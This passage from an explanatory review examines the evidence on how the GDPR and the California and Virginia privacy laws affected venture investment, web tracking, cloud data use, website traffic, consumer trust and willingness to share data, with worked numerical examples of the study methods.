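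A rough calculation shows how much diversion of deals to the US could inflate the estimate. About two-thirds of the deals in the June 2025 data went to American firms, so suppose there were 100 European deals and 200 American ones. If 19 deals left Europe and all of them went to the US instead, Europe would have 81 deals and the US 219. Europe would have lost 19% of its deals, but the method would give an estimated loss of 26% because US deals also grew by 9.5%. Even in this extreme case, most of the published estimate would reflect deals Europe actually lost. The comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result, which also makes it less likely that diversion to the US explains the gap.

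Comparing European firms with American ones understates the GDPR's harm to European investment if the law also held back American firms. Johnson cites work by Kircher and Foerderer in which US app start-ups received slightly less venture funding after the law than US firms selling business software.

It is harder to establish whether Europe would have kept pace with the US without the GDPR. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reported the 2021 article's finding as a 36% drop "compared to American or other global startups". MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* described the same number as a fall within the EU, but added that the EU had been flat from 2017 to 2018 while other regions grew by 50%, which is already a gap of a third. On those figures, the GDPR kept European investment out of a boom rather than shrinking it, and we can attribute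 the whole gap to the law only if the boom would otherwise have been just as strong in Europe. The similar trends before 2018 make that plausible but can't prove it.

The gap also seems to have narrowed. In the June 2025 version, deals involving US investors were down by as much as 26% in the first ten months and by about 15% at the end of 2019. This is consistent with uncertainty causing part of the fall, since uncertainty fades as investors learn how regulators behave. No version of the study goes beyond December 2019, so we don't know how the gap changed after that.

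### From missing deals to missing users

Venture deals measure GDPR's effect on the supply of technology, and fewer deals don't necessarily mean less adoption. A firm that missed out on a deal might have found money elsewhere, or might have failed even with the investment. If it would have succeeded, its customers may now use a competitor's product, perhaps an American one, leaving Europe with fewer technology firms but just as much technology use. As with the apps that never reached Google Play, the loss to users depends on how many of the missing firms would have become popular, which deal data don't measure.

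The 2018 paper also estimated that the fall in investment would eliminate between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs in young European firms. This estimate comes from dividing the fall in investment by the amount that firms had raised per employee, not from observed job losses. The range is wide because Crunchbase records only rough bands for staff numbers. The paper also noted that less investment could be good for society if the unfunded firms would have done harm.

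The deals offer an indirect test of the argument that privacy regulation increases adoption by building trust. Consumer-facing firms did worse than business-facing ones. Investors make money when a firm gains users, so consumer-facing firms should have held up better if investors had expected the GDPR to win over hesitant consumers. Investors evidently did not expect the gain in demand to outweigh the costs any time soon. They may have been wrong about consumers, and a year is not long for trust to build.

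### Does the GDPR explain Europe's technology gap?

ITIF treated the 2018 result as proof that the GDPR would make it harder for European technology firms to compete globally. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, disputes the broader claim that regulation explains why Europe has no Amazon or Google. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American ones for 73%. Bradford traces this mainly to four other causes:

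- Europe's digital market is still fragmented, so a firm that succeeds in one country struggles to expand into the next.
- Capital markets are thin, which limits how far firms can grow.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks.
- Europe has no active immigration policy for attracting foreign technical talent.

These causes, like the gap itself, existed long before 2018. They help explain why Europe started so far behind, but do little to explain why it fell further behind in the months after May 2018. Difference-in-differences removes any disadvantage that stays constant. Bradford does not really contest the smaller claim either, since the article cites the 2021 study and accepts that the GDPR is costly for small firms and may make it harder for them to raise money.

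One of Bradford's causes may have made the law's effect worse. Since 2013 the US has had 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion and the EU only 11, according to the June 2025 version of the transatlantic study. European firms that want to grow therefore depend on American investors, who pulled back the most.

The same paper puts venture investment over the past decade at about 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7% in the US. Even if the GDPR had cut European investment by 26% in every one of those years, which is far more than the studies show, Europe would have invested only about 0.27% of GDP a year without the law, and roughly six-sevenths of the gap would remain.

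## GDPR and the data collected by websites and firms

The GDPR was mainly meant to limit what firms do with personal data, and its side effects, such as lost apps and fewer venture deals, are easier to justify if it did. The evidence differs by industry. Websites cut back on tracking for a few months and then mostly resumed it, while firms that store data in the cloud cut back on data more in the second year than in the first. Website visits probably fell too, but the law also removed some of the records that would show this.

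### The vendors that websites dropped

Most websites use outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics, video and other services. When someone opens a page, their browser contacts the vendors' servers, so each vendor can record the visit. Some vendors also send back a cookie that identifies the browser.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. The average site contacted about 16 outside domains, and about 7 of them sent a cookie. The researchers found no valid control group, because the GDPR may have influenced even websites outside its scope, so they measured how far each number jumped from its earlier trend when the law took effect.

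| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Domains sending a cookie |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU site, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU site, non-EU audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU site, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU site, non-EU audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The websites in the bottom row reduced their number of vendors although the law did not require it. If that was a spillover, a researcher who used them as the control group would have estimated that vendors fell by about 5.4% on European sites with European audiences, instead of 7.6%.

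*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found a larger drop. In the week after the GDPR took effect, more than 27,000 top websites used 15% fewer vendors when EU residents visited. The number of domains in Peukert's data returned almost immediately to its old upward trend, and according to Johnson's review, vendor use returned to its earlier level within a few months.

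Cookies were a partial exception. On sites covered by the GDPR, the number of domains sending cookies stopped rising and stayed lower until the data end in November 2018. The law may not explain all of the later decline, since Apple's Safari began blocking cookies that track people across sites in September 2018 and Firefox did something similar in October. But the number had already stopped rising that summer, before either change.

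Tracking still increased each year after it returned to its old trend. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares the average number of trackers per website before May 2018 with the average from then until December 2019. The average rose from 16.6 to 22.8 where the GDPR applied and from 9.3 to 19.4 in the control group. Subtracting one increase from the other gives about four fewer trackers per website, or 15% fewer, than there would have been without the law. An earlier version, a working paper by Lukic, Miller and Skiera (2021), estimated a reduction of two trackers, or 9%.

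Both figures assume that, without the law, the two groups would have added trackers at the same pace. That is doubtful, because the control sites started with little more than half as many and had more room to add them. Even if we accept the larger estimate, the average site exposed Europeans to more trackers after the law than before it.

### Why the vendors came back

Johnson explains the reversal by comparing a website's cost of complying with its cost of breaking the law. Strict compliance is expensive for sites that rely on advertising, because advertisements earn much less without tracking cookies. The cost of breaking the law depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting one.

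Suppose a site would lose €200,000 a year by tracking only visitors who consent. In May 2018, its owner thinks there is a one in two chance of a €500,000 fine for ignoring the rule. The expected fine is €250,000, so it is cheaper to comply. A year later, no advertising firm has paid a fine, and the owner lowers the chance to one in twenty. The expected fine is now €25,000, so the site can profitably bring its vendors back. These numbers are invented, but the industry did go without a fine until the end of 2020.

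Two other findings support this explanation. When the French regulator gave websites until April 2021 to comply, Johnson and colleagues again found that sites used fewer vendors. Their study and several others found larger effects in countries where firms had described regulators as strict in a 2008 survey. Still, Johnson and colleagues don't attribute the whole rebound to weak enforcement, because the industry was growing anyway and ideas of what counts as compliance were changing.

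For most of GDPR's first two and a half years, websites asked for consent more often but were not much more private, so one premise of the argument that regulation increases adoption by building trust did not hold. Visitors who felt reassured were relying on legal protections that regulators had not yet enforced.

### Google's larger share

Peukert and colleagues estimate that the number of websites using services from Google, the largest vendor of web technology, fell by 2.6% when the GDPR took effect. Google's market share still rose by 0.27 percentage points, from 29.7% to just under 30%, because other vendors lost more.

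Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the results. Google's 29.7% share contributed about 881 of the market's 951 points, and all other vendors together contributed 70. The total rose by 16 points, or 1.7%, almost exactly what Google's gain alone would produce. An early version of Johnson and colleagues' study, which covered only the most popular sites, estimated a 17% rise. Both teams found that concentration increased, but their estimates differ tenfold, so the size of the increase is unclear.

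Websites might prefer a large vendor partly because the GDPR can make a site jointly liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data, which gives the site a reason to keep the vendor it considers most reliable. Consent could also have favoured Google if visitors were more willing to share data with a company they knew. Johnson and colleagues found no evidence for this, probably because sites rarely showed the list of vendors prominently. The vendors that lost the most market share included several of Google's competitors in advertising, while firms that sell consent and security tools were among those that gained.

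*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, concludes that the GDPR reduced some tracking but left the industry's structure largely unchanged, possibly with fewer and larger companies in control. That is a poor result for someone who worries about how much one company knows, even though fewer companies received the data.

### Data that firms keep in the cloud

Websites are unusual because they earn money from tracking. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from one of the largest cloud providers, which rents out storage and computing power over the internet, to study firms of all kinds. They compared firms that used data centres only in Europe with firms that used them only in the US, matching firms in the same industry that bought similar amounts from the provider.

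The European firms stored 12.9% less data than the American comparison implied in the first year after the GDPR took effect, and 25.7% less in the second. They used 7.8% less computing power in the first year and 15.4% less in the second. These percentages are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, and the exact second-year falls are about 23% for storage and 14% for computing. Because the falls are relative to American firms, European storage may well have kept growing, only more slowly. Manufacturers cut storage the most, by 40%, compared with 25% for software firms and 18% for other service firms.

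The fall in computing suggests that firms did more than delete old, unused files. It does not seem to be explained by firms moving their data to another provider or to their own machines, because the results were similar for firms that used only this provider, and European firms were less likely than American ones to leave the cloud. The GDPR therefore does not seem to have driven firms away from cloud computing, but those that stayed used less of it. Whether this counts as lower adoption depends on whether we measure the number of users or the amount they use, and the law was meant to prevent some of the lost use.

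Demirer and colleagues expressed these falls as a cost by estimating how firms respond to changes in the price of storage, then calculating the price rise that would have had the same effect. Their estimate was 20% in an early version of the paper and 22% in the February 2026 revision, which also gives 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers. Larger firms faced smaller increases.

However, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Data make up 23% of what firms spend on handling information, computing power makes up the rest, and handling information is a small part of most firms' costs. Across the industries in the study, the increase adds up to €18.1 billion a year. This figure counts only costs that grow with the amount of data, so it excludes fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer. It also excludes the value of any products that firms didn't develop.

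Demirer and colleagues don't test why firms kept cutting back in the cloud when websites did not, but the incentives differ. A tracker brings in money, while stored data cost money and expose the firm to a breach. A firm has reason to worry about a breach even if its regulator never inspects it. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since reorganising a firm's data takes longer than removing a tracker from a web page.

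### The travellers who refused tracking

Firms can also lose data because people refuse to share it. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied a company that receives search data from many travel websites, predicts which visitors are likely to buy and makes them targeted offers. Their control group was travel websites in non-EU countries in the northern hemisphere, where people book holidays at similar times of year. After the GDPR required opt-in consent, the company observed 12.5% fewer users. But it could follow the remaining users for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers, which made up for part of the loss.

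Part of the explanation is that many people who refused tracking had already been avoiding it. Before the GDPR, someone who regularly deleted cookies looked like a new person on each visit. Suppose a site has 725 visitors who each come four times. The 700 who keep their cookies are recorded as 700 users with four visits each, and the 25 who delete them after every visit are recorded as 100 users with one visit each. The data then contain 800 users with an average of 3.6 visits. If the 25 refuse tracking, 700 users remain, with four visits each. Recorded users fall by 12.5%, although only 3.4% of visitors refused, and the average history gets longer, although nobody has changed how they use the site.

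So the 12.5% may overstate how many people said no. Aridor and colleagues also suggest a second explanation, that people who like a travel site may both visit it more and be more willing to consent. In either case, when privacy-conscious people leave the data, the people who stay become easier to predict. They call this an externality because one person's choice affects another's privacy.

Asking for consent can even give a firm more data. Johnson describes a field experiment by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid in which a European telecoms firm emailed one group of customers to ask for marketing consent and delayed asking another. The firm could then market to more of the first group than the second, and it earned more from them. These customers already knew the firm, which probably made them more willing to agree than visitors to an unfamiliar website.

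### How much of the 12% fall was real

Website use is harder to measure when people refuse consent to tracking, even if they keep visiting. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, used data on 1,084 online firms from Adobe Analytics, a service that websites use to count page views and sales. After the GDPR took effect, the page views and revenue that Adobe recorded from EU users both fell by about 12%. These figures may overstate the declines in use and sales, because customers who refuse tracking can still visit and buy without appearing in Adobe's data.

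Goldberg, in *Balancing act*, points out that if the whole fall was in recording, the law gave people privacy without harming the websites. But if people visited less and Adobe recorded visits as fully as before, the law hurt the online economy and did little for privacy. The authors could not observe the true split, so they calculated limits for it.

The lower limit comes from comparing how visitors arrived. Recorded visits through advertisements and marketing emails fell more than visits by people who went straight to the site. If refusals hide both kinds about equally, the extra fall is a real loss caused by weaker marketing. For example, suppose that 95 of every 100 visits are direct and 5 come through marketing, and that direct visits fall by 10% and marketing visits by 20%. Refusals explain a 10% fall in both, and the other 10% of the 5 marketing visits is a real loss of half a visit,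 or 0.5% of all traffic. The estimate from the actual data is that real page views and sales fell by at least about 0.5%.

In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior*, Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024) estimated the upper limit by modelling who consents. They found that real page views fell by no more than 8.1%, compared with the recorded 11.7%. The table applies these limits to a site with 1,000 page views before the law.

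| | Page views after the law | Recorded | Missing from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real loss | 1,000 | 883 | 117 |
| Real loss of 0.5% | 995 | 883 | 112 |
| Real loss of 8.1% | 919 | 883 | 36 |

Missing records therefore explain between 31% and 96% of the recorded 12% fall in page views, so some of the missing page views were real visits that went unrecorded. The estimates cover only the first months after the law took effect, and Goldberg and colleagues thought the real losses might grow as enforcement tightened.

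### Visits to websites over 18 months

Miller and colleagues followed 6,387 popular websites in 13 countries until the end of 2019, using traffic estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb. For each website, they found five non-EU websites in the same industry whose traffic from non-EU visitors had moved most like its own before the law. They used these five to estimate how many visits the website would have had without the GDPR. This method, called synthetic control, needs a weaker assumption than ordinary difference-in-differences because the comparison is chosen to match each website's earlier traffic.

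Weekly visits to the average site were 4.9% lower than expected in the first three months after GDPR took effect, which is within the limits that Goldberg and colleagues calculated. Over 18 months, they were 10.0% lower. Most of the loss came from fewer people visiting, as unique visitors fell by 6.6% and visits per visitor fell by 0.6%.

| Websites | Change in weekly visits over 18 months |
|---|---|
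| All | −10.0% |
| Smallest tenth | −21.5% |
| Mid-sized | −5.8% to −7.3% |
| Largest tenth | −9.0% |
| Sites people visit for pleasure | −15.2% |
| Sites people visit for a practical purpose | −8.1% |
| Industries with sensitive personal data | −7.3% |
| Other industries | −12.4% |

About 55% of websites lost visits, 24% gained them and the other 21% had no detectable change, so some people may have moved from one site to another instead of using the web less. The average change gives small and large sites equal weight, but the largest tenth, which presumably receive most of the traffic, lost 9% of their visits, so total visits to the sampled sites probably fell too. The data don't include visits to sites outside the sample.

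The main doubt is whether the fall is real. SimilarWeb's estimates draw partly on websites' own visitor statistics, which leave out people who refuse tracking, and Johnson notes that it is unclear how the company corrects for them. Miller and colleagues argue that faulty records would have raised the number of visitors and lowered visits per visitor, because a site that can't recognise a returning visitor counts a new one each time. They found the opposite on sites that lost visitors, where the remaining people visited 4.8% more often. This rules out that kind of error, but people who refuse tracking could still be missing from the data altogether. That would lower visitor numbers and make the remaining visitors look more active, as happened on the travel sites.

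Their better evidence is a comparison with AGOF, a German source of audience data that does not depend on consent. The AGOF data also showed a fall, and the difference from the SimilarWeb estimate was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers treat their figures as an upper limit on the real change, apart from any spillover to the control sites, which would make the figures understate it. However, Lefrere and colleagues found no change in total traffic in a study of news sites alone. A real fall of several percent at the average website seems likely, but the 10% estimate is less certain than the number of websites suggests.

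If people did visit less, the consent notices were probably not the main reason. The share of websites showing one jumped from 39% to 62% when the law took effect, but people were no more likely than before to leave after a single page. The fall also kept growing for months after the notices appeared, when visitors should have been getting used to them. Miller and colleagues are left with two explanations that their data cannot separate:

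- Websites had less data for targeted advertising and email, so they brought in fewer new visitors. This is a supply response.
- News about data collection made people more wary. The fall was steepest seven to nine months after the law took effect, around the time that the French regulator fined Google €50 million. This would be a demand response in the opposite direction to the trust-for-adoption argument, since enforcement would have reminded people of the risk.

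Industries that handle sensitive data had smaller losses in visits, which gives some support to the trust argument because legal protection should reassure people most there. But industries differ in other ways, and a bank's website is harder to give up than a games site. Even the sensitive industries lost visits on average, so if the law did reassure their users, the effect was too weak to raise use.

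## Consumer trust in Europe after GDPR

Recital 7 of the GDPR shows that EU legislators wanted the law to build trust. The fall in website visits doesn't show whether people trusted firms more, because trust could have risen while something else pushed use down. So several research teams asked people directly, and found little sign that knowing about the law makes people trust firms with their data. People do seem to respond when a firm asks for their consent or shows them how it uses data.

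### A German survey before and after May 2018

The most direct evidence comes from Germany, where a market research company surveyed adults in April 2018, about five weeks before the GDPR took effect, and again that summer and autumn. *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing* (Keusch, 2019) contains the answers of 2,095, 2,046 and 2,117 people in the three rounds. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and smartphone ownership. They rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted Google and Facebook not to share personal data with third parties.

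Bauer and colleagues (2021) analyzed these answers. They compared people who had heard of the GDPR with people who hadn't, and checked whether trust rose among those who learned of it between the April and July rounds. Neither comparison showed an effect on trust. Farrell describes their method in a bachelor's thesis, *Information is Power* (2021), and got the same results when rerunning it.

People who hear about a privacy law may differ from people who don't. For example, those who hear about it may already be worried about a data scandal. So Bauer and colleagues also ran an experiment in the autumn round. Half the respondents read half a page about their rights under the GDPR, a quarter read a text of similar length about airline passengers' rights, and the rest read nothing. Everyone rated Google and Facebook before and after. Reading about the law had no measurable effect on the ratings.

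Farrell then tried a different model because the people who happened to get the GDPR text already trusted Facebook slightly more. The table shows the results, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Average trust without the GDPR text (0 to 10) | Estimated effect of the text | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7 | +0.08 | −0.01 to +0.18 |
| Facebook | 2.6 | +0.07 | −0.02 to +0.16 |

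Farrell calls the Google result weak evidence of an effect. Even the top of the range is a gain of less than a fifth of a point, which would leave trust in Google below 4 out of 10. The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out a big gain immediately after reading about the law. However, respondents answered the same question twice in one sitting, and some may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which could hide a gain.

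Ignorance of the law explains part of the null result. Across the three rounds, people said they had heard of the GDPR in 3,793 of 6,258 answers, but Bauer and colleagues judged that 1,250 of those came from people who couldn't show that they understood it. That leaves about 41% of answers from people who knew roughly what the law does. But explaining the law to people in the experiment didn't raise their trust, so publicity alone would probably not have helped much.

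The wording of the question may matter more. The GDPR lets a firm share data with third parties if it has a legal basis, so someone who read the text carefully had no strong reason to expect Google to stop sharing data. The survey also began weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and half a page of text may have done little to offset the scandal's effect on trust.

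Farrell also looked at whether people were comfortable with organisations sharing their data. The GDPR text made people 7.6% more concerned about Facebook sharing data for commercial purposes, and had no effect on the other five combinations of organisation and purpose. With six comparisons, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level even if the text had no effect, so this is weak evidence that information about the law alarms people.

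People who became aware of the GDPR were no more likely than others to open or close an account with Google or Facebook, which is the result most directly related to adoption.

### Awareness and irritation

Surveys in other countries suggest that many Europeans know of the GDPR but don't expect much from it. *Data Protection or Data Frustration?* (Strycharz, Ausloos and Helberger, 2020) reports a survey of 1,288 Dutch adults in the summer of 2019, 79% of whom had heard of the law. Those who had heard of it found it somewhat reasonable (4.4 out of 7) and were neutral on whether it made them feel safe (4.0). They rated the effectiveness of their individual rights at 4.2, which is lukewarm if the survey used its usual seven-point scale. Of all respondents, 83% had never taken any of seven listed steps to use those rights. Only 8% had taken the most common step, asking a company not to use their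 data for certain purposes.

Many were also annoyed by the law. The researchers asked 590 of the 1,021 people who knew the law why it irritated them. About a quarter of the reasons were that the authorities had simply imposed it. Others complained of extra work in their jobs (14%) or trouble in their private lives, such as at a club (13%). People who experience a privacy law mainly as paperwork may not find it reassuring, even if it protects them. The survey had no round before May 2018, so it can't show whether trust rose or fell.

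Strycharz and colleagues also summarise a Deloitte survey that was more favourable to the GDPR. Six months after the law took effect, 44% of 1,650 respondents in 11 countries, four of them outside Europe, believed that organisations cared more about their privacy than before. But most did not feel that organisations handled their data any better. In an EU survey of more than 27,000 people in March 2019, 67% had heard of the GDPR, but according to Farrell only 36% also knew what it was.

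### Trust in the internet across the EU

The broadest evidence is a survey series that opponents of the GDPR have used against it. In 2019 Castro and Chivot, writing for ITIF, a think tank that had also used the venture investment study to criticise the law, noted that Europeans' trust in the internet was at its lowest in a decade. They concluded that the GDPR "has had no impact on consumer trust in the digital economy" and that policymakers should give up the idea that more regulation builds trust.

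The figures come from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, publishes them in a yearly report on trust in the media. The table combines the figures in EBU (2018) with the next year's, from Advanced Television's *EBU* (2019).

| Year of report | Trust the internet | Trust social networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 36% | 21% |
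| February 2018 | 34% | 20% |
| May 2019 | 32% | 19% |

Trust fell by two points after the GDPR took effect, as Castro and Chivot say, but it had fallen by the same amount the year before, when the law did not yet apply. Advanced Television gives 36% for 2014 as well, so the decline probably began shortly before the law took effect. The series has no control group, so it doesn't show how the GDPR affected trust. If trust would have kept falling at the same pace without the law, the effect was about zero. If it would have fallen faster, the law helped, and if it would have levelled off, the law reduced trust.

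The Eurobarometer question also covers trust in the internet as a medium, alongside radio, television and the press, rather than trust in how firms handle data. The EBU blamed the decline on fake news and disinformation, and someone who distrusts the internet because of false stories has no reason to change their answer when firms handle data better. The series therefore can't support the claim that the GDPR had no effect on trust in how firms treat data, though it also shows no gain that defenders of the law could cite.

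Later figures don't show a recovery, but they are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The EBU's 2020 report found that the internet and social networks were the least trusted media in 85% of the countries surveyed, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2020). *Europeans' trust in institutions remains low* (Dan, August 2026) reports a survey by Eurofound, an EU research agency, in which social media platforms scored 3.2 out of 10, the lowest score in the survey. A European Parliament survey from autumn 2025 is more relevant because it covered data protection. *7 in 10 Europeans ‘highly worried’ about disinformation and fake AI-created content*, from Evangelical Focus, reports that more than 60% of people in southern and eastern Europe were worried about poor protection of personal data. Most of these people were therefore still worried more than seven years after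 the GDPR took effect, though they might have been more worried without it.

Low trust has not kept people off social networks. The share of Europeans who use them at least once a week rose from 33% in 2010 to 68% in late 2023, according to the European Commission's *Media use in the European Union* (2023). If trust stayed anywhere near 19%, roughly half of Europeans were using social networks every week without trusting them. This counts against the first premise of the trust-for-adoption argument, that people hold back from a technology because they don't trust it. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people may still share data with an organisation they distrust if it is a monopoly and they need its services.

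### Consent requests and labels

The best contrary evidence comes from experiments in which people saw a choice or a notice from a particular company. In the telecoms experiment in Godinho de Matos and Adjerid's *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR*, customers asked for GDPR-style consent allowed more types of data and more uses, but still tended to refuse the more sensitive uses and those less related to the service. Sales and the number of customers tied into contracts both rose.

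This gain was measured in purchases rather than survey answers, so it is stronger evidence than most of the research on trust. It is less clear that trust caused it. The researchers attribute the extra sales to more targeted marketing to households that were open to it. A customer could agree to marketing and buy more because of a good offer without trusting the company any more than before. The experiment also studied existing customers, so it doesn't show whether consent requests attract new ones.

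Another reason that agreeing to share data is a poor measure of trust is that it depends on how the firm asks. The American Marketing Association's *Persuasion vs Transparency* (2025) summarises research on nearly 1,400 firms' requests for consent under the GDPR. About 26% of the firms relied only on persuasion, and another 24% mixed persuasion with information. In field and laboratory experiments, significantly more people agreed to the mixed requests than to those that only gave information. A rise in agreement after a new law may therefore reflect more persuasive wording rather than greater trust.

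However, more detailed consent doesn't seem to deter people. In a 2018 German study, *Collecting survey and smartphone sensor data with an app*, researchers used a GDPR-compliant consent process to ask about 4,300 people for their location, phone and text message logs, app use and access to their address books. About 650 took part, and people were as willing to share this data as participants in earlier studies were to share much less. This compares separate studies, though, and people may be more willing to give such data to researchers than to an advertiser.

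Fox, Lynn and Rosati (2022), in *Enhancing consumer perceptions of privacy and trust*, tested a label as an alternative to long privacy policies. Modelled on food nutrition labels, it summarised in one box how a fictional online shop used personal data, who received it and what rights customers had. One version also let people agree to or refuse each use. The labels improved people's perceptions of risk, control and privacy. In a second study, people with better perceptions of privacy found the shop more trustworthy and were more willing to buy from it and give it their data.

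These results measure intentions towards a fictional shop, and the participants were shown the label. Real customers are less attentive. In a German survey by eco, an internet industry association, 66% said that privacy policies were too long to read in full, and 55% assumed they would have to agree anyway to use the service. A label also helps an unknown shop most, because the shop has no brand to reassure people.

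### Trusting a law and responding to a choice

Together, these results suggest that a law does little for trust just by existing, even when people know about it, but that a choice or a clear signal at the moment of use can change what they do. In the Dutch survey, respondents thought the right to refuse cookies was slightly less effective than the average right, yet they were much more motivated to use it (4.0, against 3.3 or less for every other right). Websites offer them that choice every day, while to move their data to another company they have to remember that the right exists and write to someone. Tucker's finding that Facebook's privacy controls made personalised advertisements more effective fits the same pattern.

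The evidence only suggests this distinction, since no experiment has compared the two directly. The German researchers measured trust in two famous companies, the telecoms researchers measured permissions and sales, and the label researchers measured intentions, so some of the contrast may come from these different measures. Some American evidence also suggests that state privacy laws led people to share more data.

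Even if the distinction is right, the law still matters, since the GDPR is often the only reason firms ask for consent. People can respond to the choice without knowing which law requires it. A right to refuse could also raise use without raising trust. Suppose someone would pay €10 a month for a service that costs €7, but would give up €5 a month to keep their data private. If the service insists on collecting the data, they would be €2 worse off using it, so they stay away. If they can refuse, they are €3 better off and sign up, though they trust the company no more than before. The company gains €7 a month, whereas a free service funded by advertising data would gain very little from the same person.

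## Privacy laws in California and Virginia and the sharing of personal data

Two American studies measured people's behaviour after a state privacy law took effect, whereas the German and Dutch surveys recorded what people said about the GDPR. One study counted the shopping receipts people shared with an app, and the other tracked which kind of lender they asked for a mortgage. In both, people seemed to become more willing to share their data. This is the strongest behavioural evidence for the argument that regulation increases adoption by building trust. However, the effect on receipts may be much smaller than the headline figure, and the two studies are hard to reconcile.

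### What the state laws require

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so states have passed their own. California passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in June 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. *The cost of privacy* (Gupta, McGowan and Ongena, 2023) attributes its quick passage to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Californians can find out what personal information a company holds about them, have it deleted, and stop the company from selling it. A company can't charge people more or serve them worse for using these rights. The CCPA covers any business with revenue above $25 million a year, and some smaller ones that deal heavily in personal data. If poor security leads to a data breach, each victim can sue for $100 to $750.

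*In Privacy We Trust* (Demirci, Israeli and Ascarza, 2025) describes two further laws that took effect on 1 January 2023. The California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA) lets people correct their data, limit the use of sensitive data, and opt out of advertising based on their activity on other websites and apps. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act lets people see, correct and delete their data, and refuse targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some kinds of profiling. It also requires companies to get consent before using sensitive data such as precise location.

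In California and Virginia, a firm can collect and sell most other data until the person opts out, whereas consent under the GDPR has to be opt-in. Firms therefore lose less data under the state laws than under the GDPR, because people who do nothing continue to share theirs.

### The receipt app

Demirci and colleagues studied an app whose users upload shopping receipts to earn points they can redeem for gift cards. Brands pay the company to promote their products and to learn what people buy. The researchers took more than 15,000 people who had joined in the first week of October 2022 and followed them until March 2023, with users in other states as the control group.

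Ordinary difference-in-differences was unsuitable because the two groups did not follow parallel trends before the laws. Demirci and colleagues therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the control users whose uploads moved most like those of users in California and Virginia, and to the earlier weeks most useful for the comparison. The invented figures below show why the weights matter.

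| | Weekly receipts in three weeks before the law | Weekly receipts after |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the law | 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Control users A | 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Control users B | 3.0, 2.6, 2.2 | 2.0 |

Average receipt uploads by users covered by the law rose by 0.8, from 4.2 to 5.0. The average for the two control groups combined fell by 0.1, so the ordinary method gives an effect of 0.9 receipts. But uploads in group B were already declining, so that group is a poor guide to what would have happened without the law. The synthetic method puts nearly all the weight on group A, where uploads rose by 0.4, and gives an effect of 0.4 receipts.

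Receipt uploads rose by 9.2% relative to the weighted control group, or about 0.38 receipts per user per week. Users also shared receipts from about 5% more stores. The share of users who had linked an email or shopping account to the app, which means handing over a password, rose by 0.35 percentage points from about 3%. In slides about the study, Demirci and colleagues put this rise at 0.2 points.

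The users had all joined before the laws took effect, so the study measures how much existing users shared. It can't show whether the laws led anyone new to try the app.

### What the extra receipts are worth

Demirci and colleagues also estimated how higher rewards would affect receipt uploads. They found that one more point per offer, worth a tenth of a cent, raises uploads by about 0.196 receipts per user per week. The app could therefore get the same 0.38 receipts by adding about two points per offer. They put the cost at $0.0019 per user per week, or about ten cents a year.

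They conclude that privacy protection can influence people as much as money does, but the sum of money is tiny. The calculation probably understates it, because it counts only one offer per user each week. If each user claimed ten a week, the cost would be about a dollar per user per year. The estimate of how strongly users respond to rewards is also hard to believe. It implies that adding two points to the average reward of about 153, a 1.3% rise, would produce 9% more uploads.

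### How firm is the 9.2%?

The estimate changes a lot with the method. The table converts each percentage into receipts using the relevant control group's average uploads before the laws.

| Estimate | Rise in uploads | Receipts per user per week |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 9.2% | 0.38 |
| Method that matches users by their characteristics | 5.4% | 0.22 |
| Raw counts instead of logarithms | 14% | 0.59 |
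| Less active half of users only | 6.8% | 0.06 |
| More active half of users only | 0.6% | 0.04 |

Demirci and colleagues stress that the laws had the largest effect on the users who had been least willing to share. This is true in percentage terms, but the less willing and more willing halves of users increased their uploads by almost the same number of receipts. Low uploads are also a rough sign of reluctance, since some people shop less or forget to scan.

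The estimates for the two halves also don't match the main estimate. If the less active half gained 0.06 receipts and the more active half 0.04, the average user gained about 0.05, roughly an eighth of the main estimate. Demirci and colleagues warn against comparing the halves directly because each has its own weighted control group. But in these estimates they compared users only with others who had been similarly active, which is arguably fairer, so the true effect could be close to 1%.

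The published margins of error don't reflect this doubt because they come from resampling users at random, which treats each user as a separate test of the laws. But only two states had new laws, and a storm or a supermarket promotion in California would have affected thousands of users at once. Uploads also began to rise two weeks before the laws took effect, which Demirci and colleagues attribute to advance publicity.

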